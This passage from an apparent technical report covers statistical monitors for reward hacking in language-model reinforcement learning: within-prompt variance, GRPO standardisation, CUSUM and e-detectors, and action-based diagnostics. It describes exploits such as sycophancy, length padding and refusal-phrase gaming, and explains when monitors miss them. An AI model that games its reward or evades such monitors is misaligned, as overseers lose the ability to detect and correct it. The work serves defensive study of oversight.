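MOP replaced an earlier measure from *InfoRM*, the Cluster Separation Index. To compute it, Miao and colleagues group the policy's responses in InfoRM's representation with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing to know how many there are. For each cluster they measure the distance dᵢ from its centre to the nearest reference response, and then weight it by the number of responses in the cluster, |Cᵢ|:

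CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

In a run against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Unlike MOP, it has no expected value for a clean policy, so only changes in it are meaningful. The weighting also makes it insensitive to rare exploits. A cluster of 5 responses would have to lie about 100 times as far from the reference responses as the other 507 do to double the index. Scattered exploits may have even less effect, because the usual Python version of DBSCAN gives all isolated points the same label. The published pseudocode would treat these points as one cluster, whose centre could fall in the middle of the ordinary responses. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index has some latency and requires generating responses to a separate set of test prompts.

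The proposed rule stops training when the index changes by more than 10 times its average change so far. This is unreliable at the start of a run, when the average is based on very few changes. If the changes were independent normal noise, the second change would be more than 10 times as large as the first about 6% of the time. Waiting for more changes before applying the rule would fix this, but the rule could still miss an exploit that spreads steadily, because no single change would stand out.

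The later paper tests early stopping guided by MOP on Llama2-7B with two datasets. Stopping early substantially improved the results of training against a standard reward model, when GPT-4 compared them with the model before reinforcement learning. It also did better than continuing the run with a KL penalty. Reward hacking was severe in those runs, so MOP signalled it early enough to preserve much of the policy's quality. MOP also helped to tune the penalty on Mahalanobis distance. The weakest penalty that kept MOP low was 0.1, which also did best in GPT-4's comparisons.

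The paper reports no false-alarm rate, but a developer could measure one before training starts. The developer would use half of the reference responses to define the cloud and treat the other half as a new policy's responses, with the same filter and mapping as in the real run. Repeating this with many random splits shows how much MOP varies when nothing has changed. The developer could also use these splits to set the threshold for a single response, without the chi-squared distribution, at the distance that only 1% of the held-out responses exceed.

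## Tracking the spread of scores within each prompt

MOP needs a specially trained reward model and a sample from the reference policy. Group-based training such as GRPO makes comparison easier, because the other outputs in a group show what an ordinary score for that prompt looks like. GRPO already computes the group's standard deviation, or within-prompt spread, and TRL, a widely used training library, logs it by default. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practitioner's guide, calls it the most important metric in GRPO training.

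### Between-prompt and within-prompt variance

The variance of a step's pooled scores has two parts:

total variance = variance of the prompt means + average variance within prompts

Suppose prompt means have a standard deviation of 2, and outputs for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so the pooled standard deviation is 2.24. If an exploit scores 4 points above the other outputs for its prompt, that gap is 4 standard deviations within the prompt but only 1.8 in the pooled scores.

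In the running example, the alarm that counts scores above the 99.9th percentile detects a 1% exploit share in 69% of steps. These differences between prompts raise that percentile from 3.1 to 6.9 and reduce the alarm's power to about 2%. The pooled-variance alarm also loses power, because a new draw of 32 prompts changes the pooled variance by about 1.0 from step to step, while the exploit adds only 0.16.

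In this example, differences between prompts make up 80% of the total variance. Real graders have lower shares. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated 34–64% for six reward models on one data set and 45–65% for 18 graders on another. Two Claude models acting as judges had shares of 46–60%. At these shares, the same exploit would stand out by 2.4 to 3.3 pooled standard deviations.

Human ratings on the first data set barely differed between prompts, so the between-prompt differences in the graders' scores mostly did not reflect rated quality. On the second data set, differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation in human ratings, and subtracting prompt means from the scores made them less useful for selecting helpful responses from the whole pool. Prompt means can therefore contain useful information that a within-prompt monitor discards. If all 16 outputs for a prompt use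 the same exploit, the spread of their scores looks normal.

### The running example, prompt by prompt

At an exploit share of 1%, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one exploit is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%. About 5 of the 32 prompts will therefore have an exploit in their group, and nearly all of those will have only one. A single exploit adds δ²/16 to the expected variance of its group, which doubles that variance from 1 to 2 when δ = 4.

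Averaged over all 32 prompts, the within-prompt variance rises by 16%, or 2.5 standard errors. Averaging the standard deviations instead, as is typical in training logs, gives a rise of only 2.0 standard errors. The variance shows the clearer rise because squaring gives more weight to the few affected prompts.

This calculation assumes that every prompt is equally vulnerable to the exploit. If the exploit works on only one prompt in the step, all five outputs that use it may be in the same group. That group's expected variance is then 4.7, which ordinary groups would exceed less than once in 100 million. The average over the 32 prompts would rise by just 12%, so a developer who logged only the average could miss that group.

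### The rise and fall of the spread

In the running example, the average within-prompt variance has the same formula as the pooled variance, 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ², so it rises until half of the outputs are exploits and then falls. The table gives calculated values at δ = 4, with the spread taken as the square root of the average variance.

| Exploit share | Average score | Prompts with both kinds of output | Within-prompt spread |
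|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 15% | 1.08 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 56% | 1.33 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 97% | 1.89 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 100% | 2.24 |
| 80% | 3.20 | 97% | 1.89 |
| 95% | 3.80 | 56% | 1.33 |
| 99% | 3.96 | 15% | 1.08 |

The spread is the same at 1% and 99%. The average score differs between the two, but successful learning also raises the average and may also leave the spread low, so it can look the same as a takeover.

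Experiments with pass/fail rewards show both routes to a low spread. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of outputs with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69% as a model trained on answer correctness, because more groups were all right or all wrong. Accuracy levelled off at the same time. By the end of one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the checker accepted 98.8% of outputs, while 99.5% were exploits. If each output passed independently at that acceptance rate, 91% of groups of eight would have no spread. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that groups with little or no spread persisted throughout training and tended to become more common.

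Practitioners mostly watch for a fall in the spread. Von Csefalvay's sample code prints a warning when the spread drops below 0.05, and the guide says that a sudden drop often means the model has found a shortcut. The guide gives no measured runs to support this, and under the mixture model such a drop comes late. Even if all exploit outputs received the same score, the spread at δ = 4 would not fall below its starting value until the exploit share passed 94%. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on failed training runs, recommends checking group variance when the reward is stuck at zero. When the reward rises but evaluation results fall, it recommends starting with the components of the reward and an audit of the model's behaviour.

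### Why standardised scores hide the size of an outlier

A monitor needs the raw scores, because GRPO's advantages can't show how extreme an output was. If one of n scores is d above the group's mean, the other n − 1 deviations must add up to −d. Their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1), with equality when those scores are all the same. The sample variance is therefore at least

[d² + d²/(n − 1)] / (n − 1) = n · d² / (n − 1)²

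Dividing d by the standard deviation then gives at most (n − 1)/√n, which is 3.75 for a group of 16. This limit applies to the sample standard deviation. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gives GRPO's divisor as the sample standard deviation plus 10⁻⁶. With the population standard deviation, the limit is √15, or 3.87. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a lone correct answer among 16 gets this maximum whether the model found it by reasoning or by guessing.

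Among fifteen ordinary scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an exploit that scores 4 has an advantage of 2.7, as before, but one that scores 8 has an advantage of only 3.4, and one that scores 40 has 3.7. The standard deviation of the advantages is 1 with or without an exploit, so logging it doesn't help detect one.

The exploit also changes the other outputs' advantages. An ordinary output that scores 1 has an advantage of 1 in a clean group with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An exploit that scores 4 raises the group's mean to 0.25 and its standard deviation to 1.39, which cuts that advantage to 0.54. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) tries to limit this effect by assessing each output in two ways and giving less influence to scores that appear unreliable.

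Standardisation can also magnify a tiny exploit. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text game and gave them a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, the bonus was often the main difference between scores. GRPO turned differences of around 0.1 into advantages of 5 to 9. Changing the bonus by a factor of ten had no clear effect on the advantages, and in every case the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed only 0–1% of tasks.

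Those advantages look impossible for groups of four attempts, where the limit is 1.5. Wang explains that the training code standardised over every step of all four attempts, up to 200 values, which raises the limit to about 14. A developer should check which values the logged standard deviation covers before interpreting it.

A monitor based on raw spread could easily miss such an exploit. If one of 16 outputs earns a bonus of 0.1 and the scores are otherwise equal, the spread is only 0.025, but that output's advantage is 3.75. The monitor should therefore compare the raw spread with what is normal for similar groups rather than with a fixed number of points.

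### Whether normalisation dilutes extreme rewards

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* argues that GRPO's standardisation helps protect against reward hacking because it "dilutes extreme reward signals". The evidence is a stress test in which one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and most other responses earned −1. Across three model sizes, 48–53% of outputs were exploits after training with GRPO, compared with 67–68% with RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other outputs' scores but doesn't divide by the spread.

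The arithmetic supports the claim for this reward. In a group of eight responses with one refusal phrase, RLOO gives that response an advantage of 6, while GRPO's standardisation shrinks it to about 2.5. But standardisation also stretches small gaps. If the phrase earned only half a point more than the other responses, RLOO would give it an advantage of 0.5, and GRPO would still give it about 2.5.

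The experiment doesn't isolate standardisation as the cause. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also divides by the group's spread, the smallest model produced exploits in 67.2% of its outputs, about the same as with RLOO. The largest model in the comparison produced them in 45.5% of its outputs with DAPO, the lowest rate of the three algorithms. The RLOO runs also applied the KL penalty differently, by including it in the reward.

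Wang did isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, and in those experiments it was harmful. With the prediction bonus unchanged, removing only this division raised the success rate from 1% to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus. This is consistent with the multimodal result because the bonus was small and the refusal reward was large, but it means that a developer can't count on GRPO to slow an exploit.

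### Spread and the learning signal

Most research on within-prompt variance treats it as a measure of how much a model can learn from a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks outputs, while the variance of its scores depends on how far apart it scores the outputs the policy is likely to write. It builds on a link between this variance and the gradient, which determines how strongly training changes the policy. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement from a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

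*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) derives a related limit for GRPO with pass/fail rewards. The absolute advantages in a group of outputs add up to the number of outputs times the standard deviation of their rewards, when a pass counts as 1 and a fail as −1. For 16 outputs, the total is 16 if half pass, 7.7 if one passes and zero if all pass. The paper's method, VIGOR, starts with a few outputs per prompt and then generates more for the prompts with the highest variance. It reached a target accuracy in mathematics with up to 2.3 times fewer outputs than standard GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result in coding with 1.49 times fewer.

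These theorems concern improvement in the reward, which an exploit also raises. In the running example, a single exploit doubles the expected variance, so with continuous scores a method like VIGOR would tend to choose prompts where an exploit had just appeared. It would then generate more outputs for those prompts, giving the policy more chances to repeat the exploit. No experiment appears to have tested this.

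Larger groups may have a similar effect. *SimHack* (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and built a simulator to predict when reward hacking begins. It reports that generating more outputs per prompt makes hacking begin sooner. This is consistent with the calculation for a 1% exploit share, in which a group of 4 has a 4% chance of containing an exploit and a maximum advantage of 1.5, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance and a maximum of 7.9.

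### Raw statistics to log

The log should include the median, 90th percentile and maximum of the within-prompt spreads at each step, not just their average. These are enough to reveal one badly affected prompt. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a simpler measure, the share of prompts whose scores vary at all. This is informative for pass/fail rewards but less so for continuous scores, which almost always vary.

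A second useful statistic is the gap between the top two scores for each prompt. In groups of 16 ordinary outputs, the average gap is about 0.5, and 0.7% of groups have a gap above 2, compared with about 59% of groups with one exploit at δ = 4. A developer can measure the gap in units of the step's median within-prompt spread, which a rare exploit barely changes.

A simple alarm can count the prompts with such an isolated top score. If it fires when at least 3 of the 32 prompts have a gap above 2, the false-alarm rate is about 0.1% per step and the power at ε = 1% is 55%. At the same false-alarm rate, a test on the average within-prompt variance has about 30% power. The gap alarm is somewhat less powerful than a count of scores above the 99.9th percentile when all prompts have the same mean, but differences between prompt means don't affect it.

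Its power is 88% at an exploit share of 2% and 99% at 5%. It then falls to 80% at 20% and to 2% at 50%, because two exploits in the same group mask each other. By then the within-prompt variance has risen far above its normal level, so the two alarms work best together. After a takeover, neither alarm goes off.

These figures are calculated for normally distributed scores, and no published study has tested the alarms in a training run. Real groups will probably have more harmless gaps, since a legitimate output can also score far above the others in its group. A developer can measure how often this happens by scoring groups of 16 outputs from the reference policy.

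The gap alarm also fails if exploits don't score higher than the best honest outputs. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found heavy overlap between the two above a score of 0.85, with 32 genuine and 74 sycophantic responses in one task, and 2 genuine responses and 303 exploits in a coding task. The exploits formed a growing subgroup, as the mixture model assumes, and reached 26–42% of outputs, but they were distinguishable in the reward model's internal representation, not in its scores.

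### The missing spread curves

No published run appears to show the within-prompt spread before, during and after a known exploit emerges. Wang came close, but logged only batch averages of the prediction bonus. Wang's warning rule instead combines falling entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's choices are), near-perfect predictions and episodes close to the maximum length.

CHERRL would be a good place to measure the curve, because Wang and colleagues can date the start of each exploit. They report average scores and how common the exploit is, but not the spread. Because the bonus is 0.5, an exploit unrelated to the clean rating adds 0.25p(1 − p) to the variance, where p is the share of outputs that earn the bonus. This addition peaks at 0.0625, when half of the outputs earn the bonus. If the clean ratings have a within-prompt standard deviation of 0.25, the spread would rise from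 0.25 to 0.35 at the peak, which should be easy to see when averaged over many prompts.

The real curve can be computed from the prompt, step and score of every output, which CHERRL's logs already contain. CHERRL's code is public. There are also plans to release the *SimHack* data, which include rewards and detected exploits at each step for more than 19 million outputs.

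## False alarms from repeated testing and from honest improvement

A monitor tests every step, so a false-alarm rate that looks small for one step can be large for a whole run. In the running example, the alarm that requires four of the 512 scores to exceed the 99.9th percentile of reference scores goes off in 0.19% of clean steps. Over k independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

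1 − (1 − α)^k

where α is the rate per step. For 1,000 steps at 0.19%, this is 85%.

Requiring more high scores makes false alarms less frequent, but the alarm then takes longer to fire when an exploit is present. The table gives calculated values.

| High scores required | False alarms per step | Chance of a false alarm in 1,000 steps | Average wait at ε = 1% | Average wait at ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
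| 4 | 0.19% | 85% | 1.5 steps | 4 steps |
| 5 | 0.019% | 17% | 2 steps | 8 steps |
| 6 | 0.0016% | 1.6% | 3 steps | 20 steps |

At ε = 1%, going from four to six adds only a step and a half to the wait. The waits are calculated for a fixed exploit share. Training normally raises that share, which would shorten them.

The usual rule for choosing a threshold is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm probability allowed for the run by the number of tests. Allowing 5% over 1,000 steps leaves 0.005% per step, so the alarm has to require six.

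Stricter thresholds need a more accurate cut-off. If the estimated 99.9th percentile is slightly too low, so that 0.13% of ordinary scores exceed it instead of 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm in 1,000 steps rises from 1.6% to 6–7%.

### When the tests are not independent

The formula overstates the chance of a false alarm when tests share data. If a monitor pools the last ten steps and runs a test after each new one, successive tests share 90% of their scores, so one unusual step affects ten tests in a row and false alarms come in bunches. A run of 1,000 steps contains only 100 non-overlapping windows. At 0.19% per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is between 17%, the value for 100 independent tests, and 85%, the value for 1,000.

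Lasting changes in the scores make false alarms more likely. Each policy in a run is a small modification of the previous one, so a change that appears at one step usually persists. If the standard deviation of ordinary scores rises by 10%, the false alarm rate for the four-score alarm rises from 0.19% to 4% per step and stays there, so a false alarm within the next 100 steps is almost certain. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a monitor of language-model interactions should look for a change in how each observation depends on the past, because the observations may be dependent even before any change.

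### CUSUM and average run length

Testing each step separately also ignores evidence that accumulates across steps. At an exploit share of 0.25%, a step has on average about 1.6 scores above the cut-off, compared with 0.5 for a clean step, and only about one step in 190 has six or more. Together, 20 such steps contain about 31 high scores, compared with about 10 in 20 clean steps.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that adds up such evidence. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, write it in a multiplicative form:

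M_n = L_n · max(M_{n−1}, 1), with M₀ = 0

Here L_n is the likelihood ratio for step n, or how many times more probable the step's data are with the exploit than without it. The alarm fires when M reaches a threshold c. If the monitor uses the count of high scores and is tuned to a 0.25% share, a step with no high scores multiplies M by 0.35, a step with one multiplies it by 1.07, and a step with three multiplies it by almost 10. M restarts from 1 whenever it has fallen below 1, so evidence against an exploit doesn't build up over a long clean stretch and delay detection of a later one.

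The standard measure of false alarms for such methods is the average run length, the average number of steps before the first alarm when nothing has changed. Among procedures with the same average run length, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a change if the distributions before and after the change are known.

A threshold of c guarantees an average run length of at least c. Setting c at 63,000 therefore matches the alarm that requires six high scores, which has an average run length of about 63,000 steps. Shin and colleagues also give an upper bound on the average delay:

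ln(c)/D + V/D² + 1

where D and V are the mean and variance of ln L_n once the exploit is present. For a share of 0.25%, this comes to 21 steps, compared with 190 for the single-step count. At a share of 1%, the same CUSUM takes about three steps, so it loses almost nothing on larger exploits.

If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, a monitor whose average run length (the mean time to a false alarm) equals the length of the run still gives at least one false alarm in about 63% of clean runs.

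### E-detectors

CUSUM requires a known distribution of scores before the change. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), that requirement makes classical change detectors impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI. E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, replace the likelihood ratio with any non-negative factor L_n whose expected value, given everything observed so far, is at most 1 when nothing has changed.

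The idea is easiest to follow as a bet. At every step a gambler adds one coin to the pot and stakes the whole pot on a change having occurred, which multiplies it by L_n:

M_n = L_n · (M_{n−1} + 1)

Without a change, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so on average the pot holds no more coins than the gambler has put in. The gambler adds one coin per step, so if the alarm fires when the pot reaches 1/α coins, the average run length is at least 1/α steps. This bound holds even when the data aren't independent, and the threshold can be set without a simulation.

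For events that either happen or don't, a suitable factor is

L = exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ · exp(λ))

where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and λ is a positive number that sets the size of the bet. The guarantee holds as long as the probability of the event, given the past, never exceeds p₀. It may vary below that limit in any way.

A monitor could apply this to high scores, but it should count prompts rather than outputs, because high scores can cluster within a prompt and push the probability above p₀. It could count a prompt when at least one of its 16 outputs scores above the cut-off. In the running example, this happens for 1.6% of prompts without an exploit and for 13.7% at ε = 1%.

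Choosing a larger p₀ allows for harmless changes. If p₀ allows the rate of high scores to triple, the guarantee still holds when all ordinary scores rise by about a third of a standard deviation. At ε = 1%, with the average run length still set at 63,000 steps, this margin lengthens the delay from two or three steps to about six.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the basketball results of the Cleveland Cavaliers. They assumed only that no game's score difference exceeded 80 points, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

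A developer may prefer to limit the probability of any false alarm during a run. The gambler can then start with one coin in total and divide it among the possible starting steps. For a run of 1,000 steps, starting a bet of a thousandth of a coin at each step and stopping at 20 coins keeps this probability below 5%. This is roughly the same as a threshold of 20,000 coins in the original scheme. If a run has no fixed length, the shares have to shrink over time, so later changes take longer to detect.

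*Who Drifted* (2026) compares an e-process, the kind of betting score used to build e-detectors, with older methods on scores from language-model judges. The aim was to detect drift in the judge, not exploits by a policy. On two data sets without drift, a rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, gave false alarms in 75% and 67% of streams, compared with about 3% for the e-process. A calibrated version of Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, gave false alarms in only 8% and 3%, but it detected a subtle shift towards leniency in just 8% and 40% of streams, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-process.

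### Setting the threshold by resampling whole episodes

Another way to handle dependent tests is to simulate the entire monitor on data in which nothing has changed. Greenberg and Mannor (2021) did this in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* to quickly detect falls in the rewards of trained agents, for example after their surroundings changed. Rewards within an episode (one complete attempt at a task) were strongly correlated and their variance changed from moment to moment, but episodes were independent of each other.

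Their procedure, BFAR, uses a reference set of recorded episodes:

1. Draw whole episodes at random, with replacement, and join them into an artificial run.
2. Apply every test that the monitor will use, at every point where it will use it, and keep the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Set the p-value threshold so that only 5% of the artificial runs have a smallest p-value below it.

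The threshold therefore accounts for overlap between tests without a formula for it. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the monitor tested 40 times per episode over 50 episodes, each time using both the last 5 and the last 50 episodes, for a total of 4,000 tests. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00125% in each test, although most of the tests use nearly the same data.

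Greenberg and Mannor also changed the test statistic, using the covariance between rewards at different time steps in an episode to give noisy steps less weight instead of averaging all rewards equally. They then altered the environments, for example by penalizing movement more heavily or changing gravity, and ran 100 trials of each scenario in a pendulum task, a humanoid walking task and HalfCheetah.

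False alarms stayed close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes in all three environments. The new tests detected every increase in the penalty for movement, usually within a few episodes. In the pendulum task, a test on the plain average never detected the change, even when the penalty tripled. In HalfCheetah, the simpler tests sometimes did better with the first tenth of an episode than with ten full episodes, because the later rewards were noisy.

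A training monitor could resample whole prompts in the same way, keeping each prompt's 16 outputs together. Suppose the reference sample has 10,000 outputs from 625 prompts, and one prompt has four scores above the cut-off. About 5% of simulated 32-prompt steps would include that prompt and trigger the four-score alarm. The simulation would therefore show that four is too few for this grader, but a calculation that assumes independent scores would not.

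However, resampling can only reproduce variation that the reference policy already showed. Greenberg and Mannor studied a fixed agent, whereas a policy in training is supposed to change. When they shortened the pole in one of their pendulum scenarios, the weighted tests correctly detected a change but reported it as deterioration, even where the average reward had risen. This happened because rewards fell at the few moments to which the tests gave most weight.

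### When ordinary scores rise

Honest improvement causes more false alarms than chance does. When all ordinary scores rise by half a standard deviation, requiring six high scores instead of four cuts the false-alarm rate from 23% to 4% of steps, which is still one false alarm every 25 steps. When they rise by a full standard deviation, even the six-score alarm fires in about 90% of steps.

CUSUM is even more vulnerable because it accumulates small changes. The version tuned to a 0.25% exploit share starts to drift upwards once ordinary scores have risen by just under 0.2 standard deviations, and it will then eventually raise an alarm. The e-detector with the wider margin allows a somewhat larger rise, but its guarantee no longer holds once improvement pushes the rate of high scores above p₀.

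If every score has risen by the same amount, re-centring the scores or raising the cut-off by that amount restores both the false-alarm rate and the power. If the spread has changed, the monitor must also rescale the scores.

The monitor has to estimate the centre and scale from scores that may already include exploits, so the choice of measures matters. At an exploit share of 20%, the running example has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.89. The exploits have widened the distribution, so re-centring and rescaling with these values puts the cut-off at 6.6, and on average fewer than one of the 102 exploit outputs exceeds it. The median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) respond much less to a minority of high scores. Using them puts the cut-off at 4.9, and about 18 exploit outputs exceed it.

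Re-centring also reduces power if the exploit's own scores don't rise. A fixed phrase that the grader overrates may always score around 4, however good the other outputs become. Once ordinary scores have risen by 0.5, the separation is 3.5, and the power of the four-score alarm at ε = 1% falls from 69% to 54%. After a rise of 2, the power is 4%. By then the policy also gains less from the exploit, so training reinforces it less strongly.

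A third difficulty is finding a clean period for the baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in long dialogues with language models. Performance began to decline at the first turn, so it fell even in the dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour. For one measure, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% false-alarm target. Another monitor took so many turns to build its baseline that it couldn't give an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. A training monitor that waits 70 steps before freezing its baseline, as rlwatch does by default, also can't give an alarm during that wait.

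False alarms are hardest to avoid when only some outputs improve, because a newly solved type of problem can produce the same scores as a new exploit. When it does, any test that uses only the scores will flag both equally often, and neither re-centring nor a stricter threshold will help tell them apart. If such improvements are nine times as common as exploits, nine out of ten of these alarms will be false, even if chance alone never triggers one.

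### Looking for exploits in the policy's actions

The policy's choices might distinguish an exploit from an improvement if scores can't. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a study posted on LessWrong in August 2026, tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model played Wordle, in which the player has up to six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word. It could choose from only 156 words, so the author could compute the exact probability of every guess.

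The flawed score gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong position than for one in the right position. The true score rewarded solving the game and doing so in fewer turns. A policy counted as exploiting the flawed score if it had a higher flawed score and a lower true score than a common starting policy.

Reinforcement learning failed in seven attempts to produce a policy that exploited the flawed score. In most of them, exploiting the score earned only about 0.03 or 0.04 points more than playing well. In the sixth, the author raised this advantage to about 1.2 points by adding up the score over turns, so that longer games earned more. The average game lengthened from 5.4 turns to 6 during training, but had shortened to 3.75 by the end. The author then created exploiting policies by training the model on games from a scripted player that pursued the flawed score.

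The test for exploits used 2,000 games logged from an honest policy, which picked words at random 15% of the time. For each turn of a logged game, the author divided the new policy's probability of the chosen word by the logging policy's, then multiplied these ratios across all turns to get the game's importance weight. Most weights are close to 1 if the two policies behave alike, but a few games carry nearly all the weight if they differ greatly. The effective sample size, as a share of the 2,000 games, measures how much the policies overlap. Before seeing the results, the author decided to treat estimates as unreliable when the overlap was below 0.05.

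| Policy | True score | Overlap | Actions at the exploration floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, slightly different training | about the same | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed score, no lasting exploit | about the same | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse at the game | lower | 0.12 | 12% |
| Honest improver | much higher | 0.03 | 1% |
| Exploit certification withdrawn | about the same | 0.00 | 12% |
| Three exploiting policies | lower | 0.00 | 15–16% |

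Low overlap does not reliably distinguish exploits from honest improvement, because a policy can also move far from the logged one by getting better. Overlap collapsed for all three exploiting policies in the test, which left out a fourth policy that also met the definition. But overlap also fell below the threshold for the best honest improver, whose true score was about double that of the starting policy, and stayed above it for a policy that had simply become worse.

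Reweighted reference scores lose overlap in the same way, even without an exploit. If scores are normally distributed and their average rises by m standard deviations, the overlap is exp(−m²), which drops below 0.05 once m exceeds 1.73.

### Whether any diagnostic was specific to exploits

A fairer comparison needs an honest policy that is as far from the logged policy as the exploiting policy is. Changing how randomly the honest policy chose its words, until its importance weights varied about as much as the exploiting policy's, produced a usable match for only one of the three exploiting policies. That exploiting policy solved 64.5% of games, up from 53% for the starting policy, but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took longer. A monitor that tracked only the solve rate would have recorded an improvement. Matching the second exploiting policy required so much randomness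 that the honest policy played poorly. For the third, even a much more random version of the honest policy was still too far from a match.

The author split the 2,000 games into 20 subsets and computed six diagnostics on each, including the overlap and the largest weight. Three of the six separated the two policies perfectly. Any two policies differ in some way, so separating them doesn't show that a diagnostic is specific to exploits. The author therefore also required a diagnostic to correlate more strongly with the gap between the estimated flawed score and the estimated true score than with the variance of the weights, which measures distance from the logged policy. The difference in correlation strength had to be at least 0.15.

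None of the six passed. Overlap came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 against a required 0.50. With only 20 subsets, the standard error of that correlation is about 0.2, so the experiment can't distinguish a near miss from a pass. The estimates of the gap were also unreliable because they used the same importance weights that had collapsed. The experiment found no specific diagnostic, but this is only weak evidence that none exists.

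### The exploration floor

Counting how often each new policy chose words that the logging policy rarely picked ordered the policies better than overlap did. The logging policy explored at random 15% of the time, so each of the 156 words had a probability of at least about 0.15/156, or 0.1%. The honest policies chose words near this minimum for at most 5% of their actions, the worse policy for 12% and the exploiting policies for 15–16%. The honest improver had moved far from the logging policy, but mostly by choosing more often among words that already had a higher probability under that policy.

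The study presents this as a candidate signal that could fail in two cases, neither of which it tested: an exploit that uses only plausible words, and an honest policy that prefers unusual ones.

The policy whose certification the author withdrew comes close to the second case. It originally qualified as exploiting because its true score seemed to fall by 0.051, but two more runs of the same recipe, measured with less noise, gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. The original result was a false alarm, which becomes likely when someone tries many candidates and keeps the one that passes. The policy still made 12% of its choices at the floor, the same as the worse policy, without any clear loss of true score. It isn't a typical honest policy, because it had learned from a player that pursued the flawed score in its early turns, but it shows that a policy can take a high share of unusual actions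 without a lower true score.

The results come from one random seed, one flawed score and exploits copied from a script. The measure also depends on a short, fixed list of actions. A language model produces a sequence of tokens, and almost any long sequence is improbable as a whole, so a developer would first have to define an unusual action. A newly learned way to solve a problem could easily count as unusual.

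### What happens when only high scores are compared

A result in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* seems to rule out score-only tests. The researchers collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with reward model scores above 0.85. The genuine responses averaged 0.91 and the exploits averaged 0.89.

The paper acknowledges that the selection largely produced this similarity. Choosing only high scores removes most of the difference between any two groups. In the running example, exploits score 4 points higher than ordinary outputs on average. Among outputs above the 99.9th percentile, the averages are 4.3 and 3.4, a difference of only 0.9 points.

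The comparison shows that a developer can't tell from a high-scoring response's exact score whether it is an exploit, which matters for anyone who reads flagged outputs from the highest score down. The comparison doesn't show whether a monitor could detect the exploits as a group, because the tests for a small cluster depend on how many outputs score high, and the researchers fixed those numbers at 500 each.

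In the paper's analysis without this balancing, however, exploits made up 70% of the responses above 0.85 in the sycophancy task, 92% in a task where the exploit was excessive length and 99% in the coding task. A high score was strong evidence of an exploit in those samples, but they came from policies that had already learned to exploit the reward model. The proportions would be far lower when an exploit first appears. Calculating a false-alarm rate would also require knowing how often an honestly improving policy scores above 0.85. The 500 genuine responses can't be used to estimate this, because they are preferred answers from an existing data set rather than outputs of a policy in training.

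On the balanced set, other methods separated the groups much better than the score did. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave genuine responses an average of 0.78 and exploits 0.34. The paper's auditor, a classifier that uses the reward model's internal representation, gave them averages of 0.89 and 0.21, respectively. In the coding task, the auditor wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine high-scoring responses and missed 5.2% of exploits.

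Those error rates would be too high for a monitor that checked every output. At those rates, an auditor checking all 512 outputs in the running example at ε = 1% would flag about 28 ordinary outputs and 5 exploits per step. If it checked only outputs above the 99.9th percentile, it would flag about 4 exploits per step and one ordinary output every 35 steps. If honest improvement then raised all ordinary scores by half a standard deviation and the cut-off stayed fixed, the auditor would wrongly flag one output about every seven steps. Without the auditor, the count of outputs above the cut-off would then include two or three ordinary outputs per step.

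## How early the tests detect an exploit

Detection delay is the time from an exploit's first appearance to the alarm, and it depends mainly on the test and on how fast the exploit spreads. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the measured fall in true quality, and it also depends on how much harm each exploit output does. A short delay can still leave too little lead time. A delay of 20 steps leaves no time to act if the exploit takes over within 15 steps, while a delay of 210 steps may leave plenty if the exploit stays rare for 200 steps and then spreads slowly.

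### Growth of a rare exploit under reweighting

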